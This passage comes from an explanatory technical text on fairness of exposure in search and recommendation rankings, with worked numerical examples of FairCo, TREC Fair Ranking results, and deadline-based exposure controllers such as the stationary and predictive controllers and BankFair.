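*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, which Biega co-wrote five years later, tests whether relevance scores are reliable enough for this use when a system infers them from clicks. The researchers simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles. The inferred scores stabilised as data accumulated, varied little between runs and were higher, on average, for more relevant items. But equity of attention depends on the ratios between scores, and the inferred scores for individual items correlated only weakly with the true ones. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all fell below the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.3. Average scores for groups were much more accurate, which suggests that inferred scores are safer to use for dividing exposure between groups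 than between individuals.

The paper also raises the question of whose benefit relevance should measure. An employer may value an applicant who will stay for years, while the applicant may benefit most from being seen by employers likely to make an offer. A score built from employers' clicks reflects only the employers' interests.

Biega and colleagues offer *equality of attention* as an alternative for suspect rankings. It needs no new algorithm, because the operator can enter the same relevance for every item. The three flats would then each earn a third of a unit per search, and the accounts would balance exactly after every third search. But if the program also used those equal scores to calculate quality, every order would count as perfect and the quality floor would have no effect. To keep protecting users, the operator would have to calculate quality from the original scores.

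### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

From 2019 to 2022, teams could test these ideas on shared data in the Fair Ranking Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme for search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes the first edition, which used five sequences of 25,000 searches for academic papers. Over each sequence, systems were supposed to give groups of authors exposure in proportion to relevance. A system that shuffled the papers at random scored well on fairness but lowest on quality. The order of the systems on fairness also changed when the organizers grouped authors by how often they were cited instead of by their countries' level of economic development.

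In 2020 the organizers judged fairness separately for each of 200 queries, each repeated 100 times. A system could no longer make up for a low place in one kind of search with a high place in another. The top systems all varied the order of their results when a query was repeated, according to Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*.

The 2021 edition focused on helping Wikipedia editors find articles to improve. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, explain that a target based only on existing relevant articles would reproduce Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance. They averaged the two. If 70% of the relevant biographies were about men and 30% about women, the target would be 60% and 40%. For geography, they averaged the articles' distribution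 with that of the world's population. This method explicitly allows for bias in the data, but nothing in the data shows that the two distributions should be weighted equally.

The next edition combined nine characteristics, including gender, occupation and an article's age, into more than 11 million categories. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* that only two teams entered the task that required 100 rankings per query. The best system had an error of 1.12 against the exposure target, compared with 2.22 for a system that ranked by relevance alone. Most of the improvement came from spreading exposure more evenly. The best system scored lower than the relevance-only system on directing exposure to the articles that were supposed to get it.

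### Worst cases, whole distributions and unwelcome exposure

*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Biega also co-wrote, revised the 2018 measure by replacing the sum of all the gaps with the largest single gap. For the 39 Boston searches, that gap would be about 1 unit under rotation and 39 under the frozen ranking, so the new measure clearly distinguishes two cases that had almost the same score under the old one.

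Besides totals, they compared how each individual's exposure and relevance were distributed across rankings. Suppose a flat has relevance of one third in each of three searches. It could receive a third of a unit of exposure each time, or one unit in the first search and none in the other two. The totals are equal, but the *Wasserstein distances* between exposure and relevance differ. The version used here sorts the three exposure values and the three relevance values, pairs them in order and averages the absolute differences. The steady pattern scores 0 and the uneven one 0.44. By this standard, taking turns in a single visible place can never be perfectly fair to equally relevant flats. Because the values are sorted, the score is the same whether the flat's turn comes first or last, so an operator who cares about delay still has to choose a window.

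In a test on 6,197 doctors' profiles from the review site RateMDs, a new method that minimized the largest gap in totals reduced that gap by 69.8%, compared with 28.3% for the 2018 method. Both methods used only totals, so the gain did not come from comparing whole distributions. Optimizing the Wasserstein distance directly reduced the largest such distance by 64.3%, barely more than the simpler new method's 62.9%. On Wikipedia data from TREC 2021, the 2018 method and the simpler new one reduced the largest gap equally well, and the 2018 method remained better by its own summed measure. An operator therefore has to choose between protecting the individual with the largest gap and reducing the sum of the gaps.

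Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that, for a class of measures, the largest gap for any group cannot exceed the largest gap for any individual. This limits unfairness to groups even when individual fairness is imperfect, but a group's gap can still grow within that limit. On one artificial dataset, the method that minimized the largest individual gap increased the largest group gap by 36%.

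Exposure can also be unwelcome. Suppose two equally relevant doctors compete for one visible place in four searches, two for good doctors and two for rude ones. If the first doctor leads both favourable searches and the second leads both unfavourable ones, each receives the two units of exposure they earned, so measured unfairness is zero. Balagopalan and colleagues correct for this by counting both exposure and relevance as negative in unfavourable searches. The first doctor's exposure is then +2 and the second's is −2, although each has earned 0. In their tests, leaving out this correction often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially between groups. Someone must decide which searches are unfavourable. The researchers labelled the RateMDs searches by hand and used a language model to classify the Wikipedia ones.

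An operator could also exploit the totals deliberately. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, *UNFair* (De Jonge and Hiemstra, 2023) shows that search results can be manipulated when fairness is amortized. For example, a shop could put its own brand first in the searches that lead to most sales and put rival brands first in searches where people rarely buy. If the measure counted every search equally, the brands' totals would still balance.

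## News articles: a ranking that corrects past inequality as clicks arrive

Guests had already reviewed the Airbnb listings, so Biega and colleagues could treat each listing's relevance as known. A news site has no such record for each morning's new articles, so it has to learn from clicks which ones users want, while its own rankings influence those clicks. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this situation called FairCo. FairCo estimates relevance from the clicks so far, totals the exposure of each group of articles, and raises the scores of groups that have had too little. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *Equity vs. Equality* (2026).

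### Why early clicks mislead

Suppose a site ranks 20 articles by number of clicks. The first user sees them in random order and clicks on the third. That article moves to the top for the second user, who is most likely to notice it there. Like the top song in the two-song example, it then gets extra clicks because of its position, even if other articles would interest just as many users. Collecting more clicks this way would not correct the error, but would make the ranking look more certain.

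Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated an extreme case in which 1,000 users picked at random from the posts in their feeds, so no post was better than any other. Early engagement still predicted later exposure almost perfectly when the feed showed the most popular posts, but not at all when it showed posts liked by users with similar histories.

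### Weighting clicks by the chance of a look

FairCo corrects for this with *inverse-propensity weighting*. The propensity is the chance that a user looks at an article in the place where the site showed it, which is the article's exposure in that ranking. Each click counts as 1 divided by this chance:

estimated relevance = (sum of 1/exposure over all clicks on the article) ÷ (number of users so far).

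Suppose 40% of the users who see an article want to read it. If the site shows it in first place to 1,000 users, it gets 400 clicks, each counting as 1. In sixth place, only about 356 of the 1,000 users see it and 142 click, but each click counts as 2.81. Dividing the weighted clicks by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.40 in both cases.

The method works because the chance of a click is the chance that a user looks at the article multiplied by the article's relevance, so dividing clicks by the chance of a look gives an estimate of relevance. The estimate is correct on average even when earlier clicks have determined the ranking, but it can be far off at first. A click in 20th place counts as 4.4, so after ten users an article there has an estimate of 0 if nobody has clicked and 0.44 if one person has.

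Every article must have some chance of being seen. If users never scroll far enough to see low-ranked articles, the site has to move some of them up at random now and then. The site also has to know how much exposure each position gives, which FairCo takes as given. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that a widely used type of model can separate the effect of position from that of relevance in click data only if the same items appear in different positions or items in different positions have similar features.

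If the exposure formula is wrong, the relevance estimates will be wrong too. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues asked 432 people to choose from lists of ten news articles. Moving an article up one place made a click only about 9% more likely. At that rate, an article in tenth place would get 46% as many clicks as an equally appealing one in first place. The formula in Morik and colleagues' simulations gives 29%, so with these users it would make the article in tenth place look about 59% more relevant than the one in first. However, participants had to choose one article from every list, so they may have looked further down than visitors to a real news site do.

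*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) evaluated such corrections in a large test on real searches from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve rankings as experts judged them. Expert judgements can differ from what users want, so this doesn't prove that the corrected estimates were wrong. But FairCo depends on those estimates more than an ordinary ranker does, because it uses their sizes as well as their order.

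### Exposure or impact

Morik and colleagues define a group's *merit* as the average relevance of its articles. Their *exposure disparity* between two groups is

(average exposure of group 1 ÷ merit of group 1) − (average exposure of group 2 ÷ merit of group 2),

with exposure averaged over the group's articles and over all users so far. It is zero when exposure is proportional to merit. *Impact disparity* replaces exposure with clicks, or with another result such as purchases. With more than two groups, overall unfairness is the average size of the disparity across all pairs.

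The two measures can require different rankings. Suppose two articles have relevance 0.6 and 0.3 and every user gets the same list. If exposure is proportional to merit, the first article gets twice as much. Since users who see it are also twice as likely to click, it gets four times as many clicks. Making clicks proportional to merit would instead require giving both articles equal exposure.

Controlling impact can make exposure less fair than no control would. If the two articles fill a two-place list, sorting by relevance produces an exposure disparity of 0.44. Swapping them for every other user removes the impact disparity but raises the exposure disparity to 1.36. Morik and colleagues found in their film simulation that optimizing for impact could also make exposure less fair. Exposure seems the better measure if the concern is which political views people encounter, and impact seems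 better if the concern is what sellers earn.

### One update at a time

FairCo sorts articles by

score = estimated relevance + λ × error.

To find a group's error, the program takes the largest disparity between any other group and this one and multiplies it by the number of users so far. This turns an average gap into a running total, much like the accounts in Biega and colleagues' method of amortized attention. The best-treated group has an error of zero. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the total affects the next ranking. Engineers call this rule a *proportional controller* because the correction is proportional to the error. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) later derived a similar rule from an optimization problem.

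Morik and colleagues describe a news site with ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles. On this site, 51% of users want to read only the right-leaning articles and 49% only the left-leaning ones. The site shows everyone the same list, and sorting it by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles in the top ten places. Their exposure averages 0.454 by the usual formula, compared with 0.250 for the left-leaning articles. The left-leaning articles get 45% less exposure although they are 4% less relevant.

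Dividing by relevance gives 0.891 and 0.510, so each user who sees this list adds 0.381 to the total gap. The table applies FairCo with λ = 0.01, assuming the site already knows the true relevance. The left-leaning articles need a boost of more than 0.02 to take the top places.

| Users so far | Side on top for the latest user | Total gap | Average gap | Boost to left-leaning articles for the next user |
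|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 5 | Right | 1.91 | 0.38 | 0.019 |
| 6 | Right | 2.29 | 0.38 | 0.023 |
| 7 | Left | 1.85 | 0.26 | 0.019 |
| 8 | Right | 2.23 | 0.28 | 0.022 |
| 9 | Left | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.018 |

After six users, the boost raises the left-leaning articles' score from 0.49 to 0.513, just above the right-leaning articles' 0.51. The seventh user sees the left-leaning articles on top, which reduces the total gap by 0.438. The boost is then too small to keep them there, so the right-leaning articles return to the top. The two sides mostly alternate after that, and the total gap stays between about 1.6 and 2.4. Because the total stays in this range while the number of users grows, the average gap keeps falling, to about 0.02 after 100 users and below 0.001 after 3,000.

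The total gap never closes, because the left-leaning articles get a large enough boost only while they are about 2 units behind. If the site reset its totals every morning and the right-leaning articles kept their small advantage, the left-leaning articles would fall about 2 units further behind each day. Carrying each group's total over to the next day would prevent this.

If a site knew its users' politics and showed each user their own side first, the average gap would be only 0.02 without any correction. The site could satisfy FairCo's measure while showing few users anything from the other side, because exposure totals do not include who saw each article. In a second experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, ranking articles separately for each political side and strongly rewarding likes and shares increased clicks on extreme articles from the user's own side by about 20%.

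### What the theorem guarantees

Morik and colleagues prove that the exposure disparity falls towards zero at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the number of users so far. This holds for any positive λ and however unfair the past was. If the controller starts after some earlier period, the gap between two groups obeys

average gap ≤ (1/τ) × the larger of *S* and (1/λ + Δ),

where *S* is the total gap at the start and Δ is the largest gap that a single ranking can add.

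The proof relies on relevance estimates lying between 0 and 1. Once a group's total shortfall exceeds 1/λ, its boost exceeds 1, so all its articles rank above those of the better-treated group and the shortfall cannot grow. While the shortfall is smaller, one more ranking can add at most Δ to it. The total therefore stays under a fixed limit, and the average shortfall per user approaches zero as the number of users grows.

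The groups must not overlap, and their merits must be positive and fixed. Ranking one group entirely above another must also give it at least as much exposure per unit of merit as the other group. This condition fails if a group deserves more exposure than the top places can provide. In the example with 20 articles, the top ten places have 1.82 times as much exposure as the bottom ten. If the right-leaning articles had relevance 0.60 and the others 0.30, proportional exposure would require a ratio of 2. Even if the right-leaning articles were always on top, an average gap of 0.075 would remain.

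The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for early rounds. If the site in the table starts with no past gap, the limit after 100 users is about 1.0, more than twice the largest gap any ranking could produce. The limit becomes informative only after about 230 users. FairCo's gap in the table was much smaller than the limit because the two sides' relevance was almost equal, while the proof covers differences of up to 1.

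The average gap can fall even if the system never makes up for past inequality. The theorem requires only that the total gap stop growing, so an old shortfall could remain in full, as it could for the overworked lecturer in Torres and colleagues' example. In practice, FairCo usually reduces a large shortfall because it keeps the neglected group at the top until the boost no longer outweighs the difference in relevance.

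The theorem also doesn't limit how bad any one user's list can be, and FairCo has no equivalent of the quality floor in the Airbnb method. Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022) point out in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* that FairCo's emphasis on fairness grows over time. With λ = 0.01, an average gap of 0.1 adds 0.1 to a group's scores after 100 users but 1 after 1,000, enough to override any difference in relevance. An operator cannot set FairCo to leave a small permanent gap in return for better recommendations.

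Usunier and colleagues' own algorithm keeps a fixed balance between fairness and good recommendations for users. In simulations with music data, it settled on the compromise the operator had chosen, reaching its fairness level quickly but taking longer to give users good recommendations. FairCo with a small λ served users well from the start and became fairer gradually. The researchers concluded that neither algorithm was better in every case.

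The theorem also uses the merit estimates as its target, so if they are wrong, FairCo will divide exposure in proportion to the wrong numbers. Even estimates that are right on average may not be enough. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) argues that proportional exposure is insufficient when a system can predict relevance less confidently for one group than for another. *FARE* (2026), a system for recommending financial content, uses a similar controller but adjusts each item's correction according to the uncertainty of its estimate. Its developers have not yet compared it directly with FairCo.

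Finally, the proof covers only exposure. Morik and colleagues conjecture that similar proofs would work for impact and other measures.

### Thirty articles and simulated users

The researchers tested FairCo with simulated users and real news articles with political ratings from the Ad Fontes Media Bias dataset. Each trial used 30 articles in two groups, left-leaning and right-leaning. Users preferred articles close to their own politics, though some were more open to the other side than others. All users saw the same ranking at any moment, and most tests ran for 3,000 users. FairCo controlled impact in these tests.

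For comparison, one ranker counted clicks and another used weighted clicks but did nothing about fairness. The first ranker's relevance estimates stayed wrong by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second's error approached zero. The second ranker produced the best rankings but reduced unfairness only slightly. FairCo reduced it substantially, with a small loss of ranking quality.

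The front-loading experiment tested whether an early run of one-sided clicks would have a lasting effect. The first block of users all leaned right, the next block of the same size all leaned left, and the remaining users were mixed. After 3,000 users, the simple counter was the most sensitive to the right's head start. The ranker with weighted clicks had the same high level of unfairness whatever the block size, and FairCo's unfairness stayed low throughout.

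This result shows that FairCo can recover from a misleading start, but the test conditions were favourable. The left-leaning block of users balanced the right-leaning one, so only the order of arrival was unusual, and the simulated users looked at each position in the ranking exactly as often as the exposure formula predicted. The researchers also measured unfairness at the end. During the first block, weighted clicks would correctly measure what right-leaning users wanted but underestimate how much left-leaning articles appealed to the full audience, so FairCo would treat the right-leaning articles' extra exposure as deserved until the other users arrived.

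FairCo also kept unfairness low when the researchers varied the share of left-leaning users or reduced the number of left-leaning articles to as few as one. A more computationally intensive method, which solved an optimization problem for each ranking, did no better.

### Films from five companies

A second simulation used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The groups were five production companies: MGM, Warner Bros, Paramount, 20th Century Fox and Columbia. From the companies' 300 most-rated films, Morik and colleagues chose the 100 on which users disagreed most, along with 10,000 users who had rated many of them. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings, then converted each rating into the probability that the user would like the film.

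Here each user received a personal ranking of all 100 films. After the first 100 users, a neural network learned individual tastes from weighted clicks, and it updated after every ten more users. FairCo again controlled the disparity in either exposure or impact, whichever the researchers chose, and slightly reduced ranking quality.

Yang and Ai (2021), in *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank*, repeated both simulations with 6,000 users and also measured exposure within the top ten places. Their measure of ranking quality has a maximum of 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top.

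| Data and method | Ranking quality, full list | Unfairness, full list | Unfairness, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, simple click counts | 0.697 | 0.174 | 0.293 |
| News, weighted clicks | 0.708 | 0.136 | 0.242 |
| News, FairCo | 0.705 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Films, weighted clicks | 0.871 | 0.232 | 0.042 |
| Films, FairCo | 0.850 | 0.021 | 0.234 |

On the film data, FairCo made the full list much fairer but the top ten less fair than with no fairness control. This can happen partly because the exposure formula assigns the top ten places in a list of 100 films only about 22% of all exposure, so FairCo can balance the total mostly with places further down. If real users seldom scroll past the tenth film, the companies would not get the exposure credited to them.

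Yang and Ai's alternative method reduced unfairness in the top ten to 0.016 on the film data, but raised it to 0.312 over the full list. To decide which result is fairer, an operator therefore needs to know how far down the list users look.

### Choosing λ

Morik and colleagues used λ = 0.01 in most of their experiments and found that it worked well throughout. A smaller value makes the correction smoother but slower. With λ = 0.001, the left-leaning articles in the earlier example would not reach the top until the 54th user, and would stay about 20 units behind instead of 2.

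A larger λ can make rankings *oscillate*, because each correction overshoots and the next one reverses it. With λ = 1, the gap left by the first user would add 0.38 to the score of every left-leaning article. On a site where relevance varied more, that could lift a left-leaning article with relevance 0.3 above a right-leaning one with relevance 0.6. With λ = 0.01, the same gap would add only 0.004, which would reorder only articles with nearly equal relevance.

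Delayed updates can make the ranking oscillate even when λ is low. If the site in the example updated its totals only after every 100 users, the first 100 would all see right-leaning articles on top. The boost would then be 0.38 even with λ = 0.01, and the next 100 users would all see left-leaning articles on top. The long-run average would still improve, but each user would get a list designed to compensate for what the previous 100 users saw.

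The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the relevance scores. If an engineer replaced the model with one whose scores ran from 0 to 100, a λ of 0.01 would have one-hundredth of its former effect relative to relevance. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Uniboost*, their study of the content feed on the shopping platform Taobao, where controllers raise the scores of advertisements to guarantee them exposure. Boosts from different campaigns accumulated until the scores had no clear meaning. They converted the scores to a common scale, based on how often users effectively finish a video, before adding any boosts. In a live test, the boosts for advertisements fell by 92% while the advertisements' share of exposure stayed stable. Someone checking a system like FairCo would therefore need to know λ, the score scale and how often the totals update.

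## Video and television: exposure targets with a deadline

FairCo compares groups with one another and keeps correcting for as long as the site runs. Many exposure targets instead have an amount and a deadline. A streaming service might promise a new artist a certain number of listeners by the end of the month, or a shopper might want at least 30% of next month's purchases to come from local sellers. In *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang, Dean and Joachims, 2024), a platform, user or regulator sets such a target, and a program turns it into a series of rankings. One of the paper's examples is a legal settlement over housing advertisements on Meta.

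### A total, a date and a price for missing it

Suppose the period contains *T* recommendation lists. Each list has some utility for the user, which is the relevance of its items weighted by position. It also gives the promoted group some exposure. The program tries to maximize

total utility of all *T* lists − φ × shortfall at the deadline.

The shortfall is the target, τ (tau), minus the group's total exposure, or zero if the group has reached the target, so exposure beyond the target adds no reward. The penalty for each missing unit of exposure is φ (phi), and a high φ makes the target almost compulsory. An operator can set several targets at once, each with its own penalty.

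Nobody can calculate this result until the period ends, but the program has to produce each list as soon as a user arrives. It therefore stores the exposure delivered so far as a running state, *s*, and uses *s*, the current relevance scores and the time to choose each list.

Suppose a video service has one featured place and 1,000 visitors a day. It promises a football documentary 1,400 featured appearances between Monday and Sunday, a fifth of the week's 7,000. The service's usual choice has relevance 0.6 every day. The documentary has relevance 0.2 on weekdays and 0.5 at the weekend, when more football fans visit. Each appearance therefore reduces utility by 0.4 units on a weekday but only 0.1 at the weekend. The penalty is 0.5 for each missing appearance.

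### Three controllers

The *myopic controller* requires exposure to keep pace with the target throughout, so a tenth of the target must be met after a tenth of the lists. It penalizes any shortfall along the way as heavily as one at the deadline. The documentary therefore gets about 200 appearances a day from Monday onwards, even though catching up would be easier at the weekend.

The *stationary controller* follows the same steady schedule but tolerates temporary gaps. It adds a boost to the documentary's score:

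boost = γ × (exposure scheduled by now − exposure so far).

The boost stays between zero and φ, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the controller reacts. With γ = 0.001, the documentary must be 400 appearances behind before it can displace the usual choice on a weekday. It falls that far behind by the end of Tuesday, then appears about 200 times a day until Friday. At the weekend a boost of just over 0.1 is enough, so the documentary catches up until it is only 100 behind. That gap remains on Sunday night, for the same reason that FairCo's total gap never closed.

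The *predictive controller* replaces the steady schedule with a forecast. It adds up the exposure so far, the exposure from the current list and the exposure that later lists will probably deliver, and raises the boost if the total is below the target. If the forecast is correct, the documentary's exposure can be left until Saturday.

| Controller | Weekday appearances | Weekend appearances | Utility lost | Penalty | Total cost |
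|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1,000 | 400 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| Stationary | 600 | 700 | 310 | 50 | 360 |
| Predictive, ideal case | 0 | 1,400 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The last row shows the best possible plan. A real predictive controller would only come close to it, because its boost takes time to build up.

The ranking of the controllers also depends on the penalty. If φ were 0.3, a weekday appearance would never be worth its cost of 0.4. The myopic controller would then wait for the weekend too, and its total cost would also be 140.

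### Why boosting scores solves the larger problem

Morik and colleagues introduced score boosting for fairness without deriving it from an overall objective. Brantley and colleagues show that it follows from the objective above in five steps:

1. Rewrite the penalty with an adjustable price, λ. The penalty equals the largest value that λ × (τ − total exposure) can take when λ lies between 0 and φ. If the group falls short, that value comes from λ = φ. If it passes the target, it comes from λ = 0.
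2. Hold λ fixed. The objective then splits into a separate term for each list, so the program can choose the current list by maximizing utility + λ × exposure, without knowing who will arrive later.
3. Adjust λ after each list. Add γ × (τ/*T* − exposure from this list), which raises the price if the list delivered less than the average needed and lowers it if the list delivered more. This is *gradient descent*, a method that improves a result through many small steps.
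4. Add up the adjustments. If λ starts at zero, then after *t* lists it equals γ × (*t*τ/*T* − *s*), which is the stationary controller's boost.
5. Turn the price into a ranking. If utility and exposure use the same position weights, a promoted item contributes (relevance + λ) × the weight of its place. Sorting by relevance + λ therefore gives the best list.

This is the same proportional control that FairCo uses, with γ in place of λ. But the stationary controller measures each group's error against that group's own schedule instead of against other groups, as FairCo does. The derivation therefore justifies the form of FairCo's correction but not its choice of target.

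The match is exact only with a fixed γ and the same position weights for utility and exposure. In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues varied the step size automatically and used the usual logarithmic weights for utility but 1/*k* for exposure in place *k*. When the weights differ, a simple sort may not give the best list, so the program solves a small optimization problem for each user.

Unlike FairCo's boost, this one is capped. When the position weights match, a promoted item can never overtake one whose relevance is more than φ higher, no matter how far behind schedule the promoted item is. By setting φ, the operator therefore decides the most utility it will give up for a unit of exposure.

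That decision is easier if the operator measures the losses its existing boosts cause. The Taobao system that Fan and colleagues describe tracks each boosting plan separately and divides the extra views it brings by the loss it causes. When they removed the plan with the lowest return in a live test, total viewing time rose by 3.49%. The result shows that the plan had substantially reduced viewing time, but the company would still have to decide whether the plan's purpose justified that loss.

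### Where the forecasts come from

To make a forecast, Brantley and colleagues sample many possible sequences of visits from past records, keeping features such as the hour and day of the week in place. They find a ranking policy that would have done well across all the sequences, and calculate how much exposure it would have delivered after each moment. Using one policy for all the sequences keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic, since a policy fitted to each sequence would use information that a live controller doesn't have. The controller keeps a separate λ for each forecast and applies the average of these values.

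Advertising companies face a similar problem when they spread a campaign's budget over a day. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes a common method that divides the day into 15-minute intervals and sets spending in each in proportion to expected traffic. *UDuo* (2025), a framework for online matching, uses past traffic to find cycles such as the mealtime peaks in food delivery. Its two pacing strategies allocated the same total budget more efficiently than uniform pacing did.

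However, traffic alone can be a poor guide because, as Chen points out, two intervals with equal traffic may differ greatly in value. The football documentary is an extreme case. The service has 1,000 visitors every day, so a schedule proportional to traffic would be the same steady schedule that the myopic controller follows. The savings come from predicting who will visit each day.

Waiting for a predicted peak also makes the shortfall larger if the prediction is wrong. Suppose only 500 people visit on Saturday and 500 on Sunday. The plan that saved all appearances for the weekend can deliver at most 1,000, which is 400 below the target. The myopic controller would reach 1,200 and the stationary controller 1,100. Both also miss the target because their schedule was based on 7,000 visits by Sunday night, so even a steady schedule needs a traffic forecast if the deadline is a calendar date.

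Chen notes that a controller that only follows a schedule cannot correct a mistake in it, and suggests updating the traffic forecast and rebuilding the schedule from time to time. The guide recommends predictive control where short-term forecasts are reliable and several constraints interact. In other cases, a simpler controller uses fewer resources and runs faster, and it can also serve as a backup.

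*FARA* (2023) plans ahead differently, by designing several future lists together and saving them for later visits instead of choosing the best list for only the next visit. In tests on three partly synthetic datasets, it produced better rankings than existing fair-ranking methods.

### Results on videos and television

Brantley and colleagues first tested the controllers on KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. It records how 1,411 users responded to 3,327 videos and covers 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. The researchers kept the 2,062 videos that every user had watched. They defined relevance as half the fraction of the video watched, capped at 1, so one full viewing counted as 0.5. They promoted two groups of two videos, with one video in both groups. One target was 1.1 times the exposure the group would have had without a controller, and the other was 3 times.

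The second dataset covered 13,000 television viewers and 217 channels, hour by hour. The task was to rank the channels for each time slot. The researchers chose one channel that people mostly watched late at night and set a target of twice its normal exposure. If exposure at rank *k* is 1/*k*, a channel that would normally rank tenth in all 48 slots of a test could double its total by moving up to fifth in every slot, or by ranking first in six slots and staying tenth in the rest. The controller can promote the channel in the slots where doing so lowers ranking quality least.

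On both datasets, the controllers performed about equally well when φ was small, because missing the target hardly mattered. As φ rose, all of them brought the shortfall close to zero, but the myopic controller lost much more utility. The stationary and predictive controllers did about equally well on KuaiRec, where the order of users had no pattern to predict. On the television data, the predictive controller did best.

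The television result is weak evidence for how much forecasting helps in practice. It covers one channel and a test period of only 48 time slots. The researchers say this made the results noisy, and they reported the median of 20 runs when comparing different numbers of forecasts. They also say their 12 weeks of data contained 288 slots, although 12 full weeks of hourly data would contain 2,016.

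A synthetic test isolated the effect of timing. Four items were always the most relevant and filled all the visible places, so without a controller, two other groups got no exposure. One group was more relevant in the first half of the 400 steps and the other in the second half. The predictive controller promoted each group at the right time and came close to an ideal controller given the whole sequence in advance. The other two controllers promoted both groups steadily throughout. The forecasts used the same relevance scores as the test itself, so they could not be wrong about demand.

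In a further experiment on the music service Last.fm, listeners with one set of tastes arrived in the first half and listeners with another set in the second. The predictive controller did worse when the researchers shuffled the training data, which removed this pattern from the forecasts but not from the test.

### What the controllers take as given

All three controllers take each item's relevance as known when they choose a list. KuaiRec comes close to this because it records nearly every user's response, but a live service must rely on predictions. If the predictions are wrong, a controller can still deliver the target exposure, because the target is fixed and, unlike FairCo's, does not depend on merit. But it will misjudge how much relevance is lost in meeting the target, and it may promote an item to the wrong people.

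An error in the exposure formula can change whether a promise of exposure counts as kept. A video in tenth place in 1,000 lists receives 100 units of exposure under the 1/*k* formula and 289 under the logarithmic one. A target of 250 units would be met under the logarithmic formula but missed by more than half under 1/*k*, so a platform that promises exposure has to state how it will measure it.

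Targets can use recorded clicks or purchases instead, but these often arrive late. Chen warns that an advertising controller may treat the delay as a shortfall and keep raising its bids, then overspend when the delayed clicks appear. A score-boosting controller with a purchase target could overcorrect in the same way.

The controllers also assume that their own rankings do not affect later demand. In the example, the documentary's relevance is 0.5 on Saturday whether or not anyone saw it during the week. But recommending it on weekdays might get people talking and bring in a weekend audience, or it might annoy visitors, who then stay away. The tests could not detect such effects because they replayed old records or used fixed scores. Brantley and colleagues deliberately leave these effects to whoever sets the target. They argue that it is easier to study how one exposure total affects, say,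 the number of suppliers than to trace the effects of millions of rankings.

### Reaching the target too late

A deadline lets a service deliver exposure at the times when doing so least reduces the quality of its recommendations, which may not be the times when exposure is most useful. In the television experiment, as the paper describes it, a place in the ranking counts the same in every time slot, however many people are watching. First place at 4 a.m. counts as much toward the target as first place at 8 p.m. Since people mostly watch the chosen channel late at night, promoting it then reduces recommendation quality least. The mathematics would allow an operator to weight each slot by its expected audience, which would stop a channel from meeting its target mainly when few people are watching.

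*Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines how quiet periods affect users. If a provider must get the same number of appearances every day, those appearances make up a larger share of recommendations on days with few visitors, and recommendation quality suffers more. The paper's method, BankFair, forecasts traffic and moves more of the required appearances to busy days, using a Talmudic rule for dividing a bankrupt person's estate.

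Suppose a provider needs 400 appearances over three days, and 100, 200 and 300 are available on those days, in proportion to traffic. The total is 200 more than the provider needs. Because the target is more than half of the total available, the rule reduces each day's number by the same amount, but never by more than half. The reductions are 50, 75 and 75, leaving 50, 125 and 225 appearances. A split in proportion to traffic would give about 67, 133 and 200, so BankFair assigns fewer appearances to the quietest day.

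Ye and colleagues compared the two rules on Kuaishou data with 174 providers, each due 1,000 appearances over about two weeks. They counted a user as poorly served if the user's list kept less than 95% of its original quality. With one underlying recommender, the proportional split met the target for 95.4% of providers and served 18.5% of users poorly. BankFair met it for all providers and served 11.8% of users poorly. With another recommender, both rules met every target, but the proportional split served 5.9% of users poorly, compared with 0.2% for BankFair.

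Ye and colleagues justify this flexibility by arguing that providers can wait for exposure, while users notice a poor list immediately. But a musician with a concert on Thursday or a documentary about a match on Wednesday is less able to wait. An operator can protect such providers by setting an earlier target, but requiring 600 of the football documentary's appearances by Wednesday night would raise the lowest possible cost for the week from 140 to 320.

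Weekly deadlines would still allow long gaps, as periodic fairness does. A show could get all its exposure on the Monday of one week and the Sunday of the next, meeting both weekly targets with 12 days without any exposure in between.

Late delivery also makes a promise harder to check while there is still time to act. On Friday night, the documentary has no appearances, whether the service is following the best plan or has overlooked it. To tell the difference before the deadline, an auditor would need to see the forecast and judge whether the weekend's traffic could deliver all 1,400 appearances.

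## Films: constraints when the groups themselves change

The controllers in the video and television tests did not model how their own rankings change demand. This omission matters more when popularity defines the groups, because a recommender that promotes an obscure film may make it popular and so move it into the group whose exposure the rule limits. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed a method for this situation in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*. Their program keeps learning while films move between groups.

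### A new winner in the disadvantaged group

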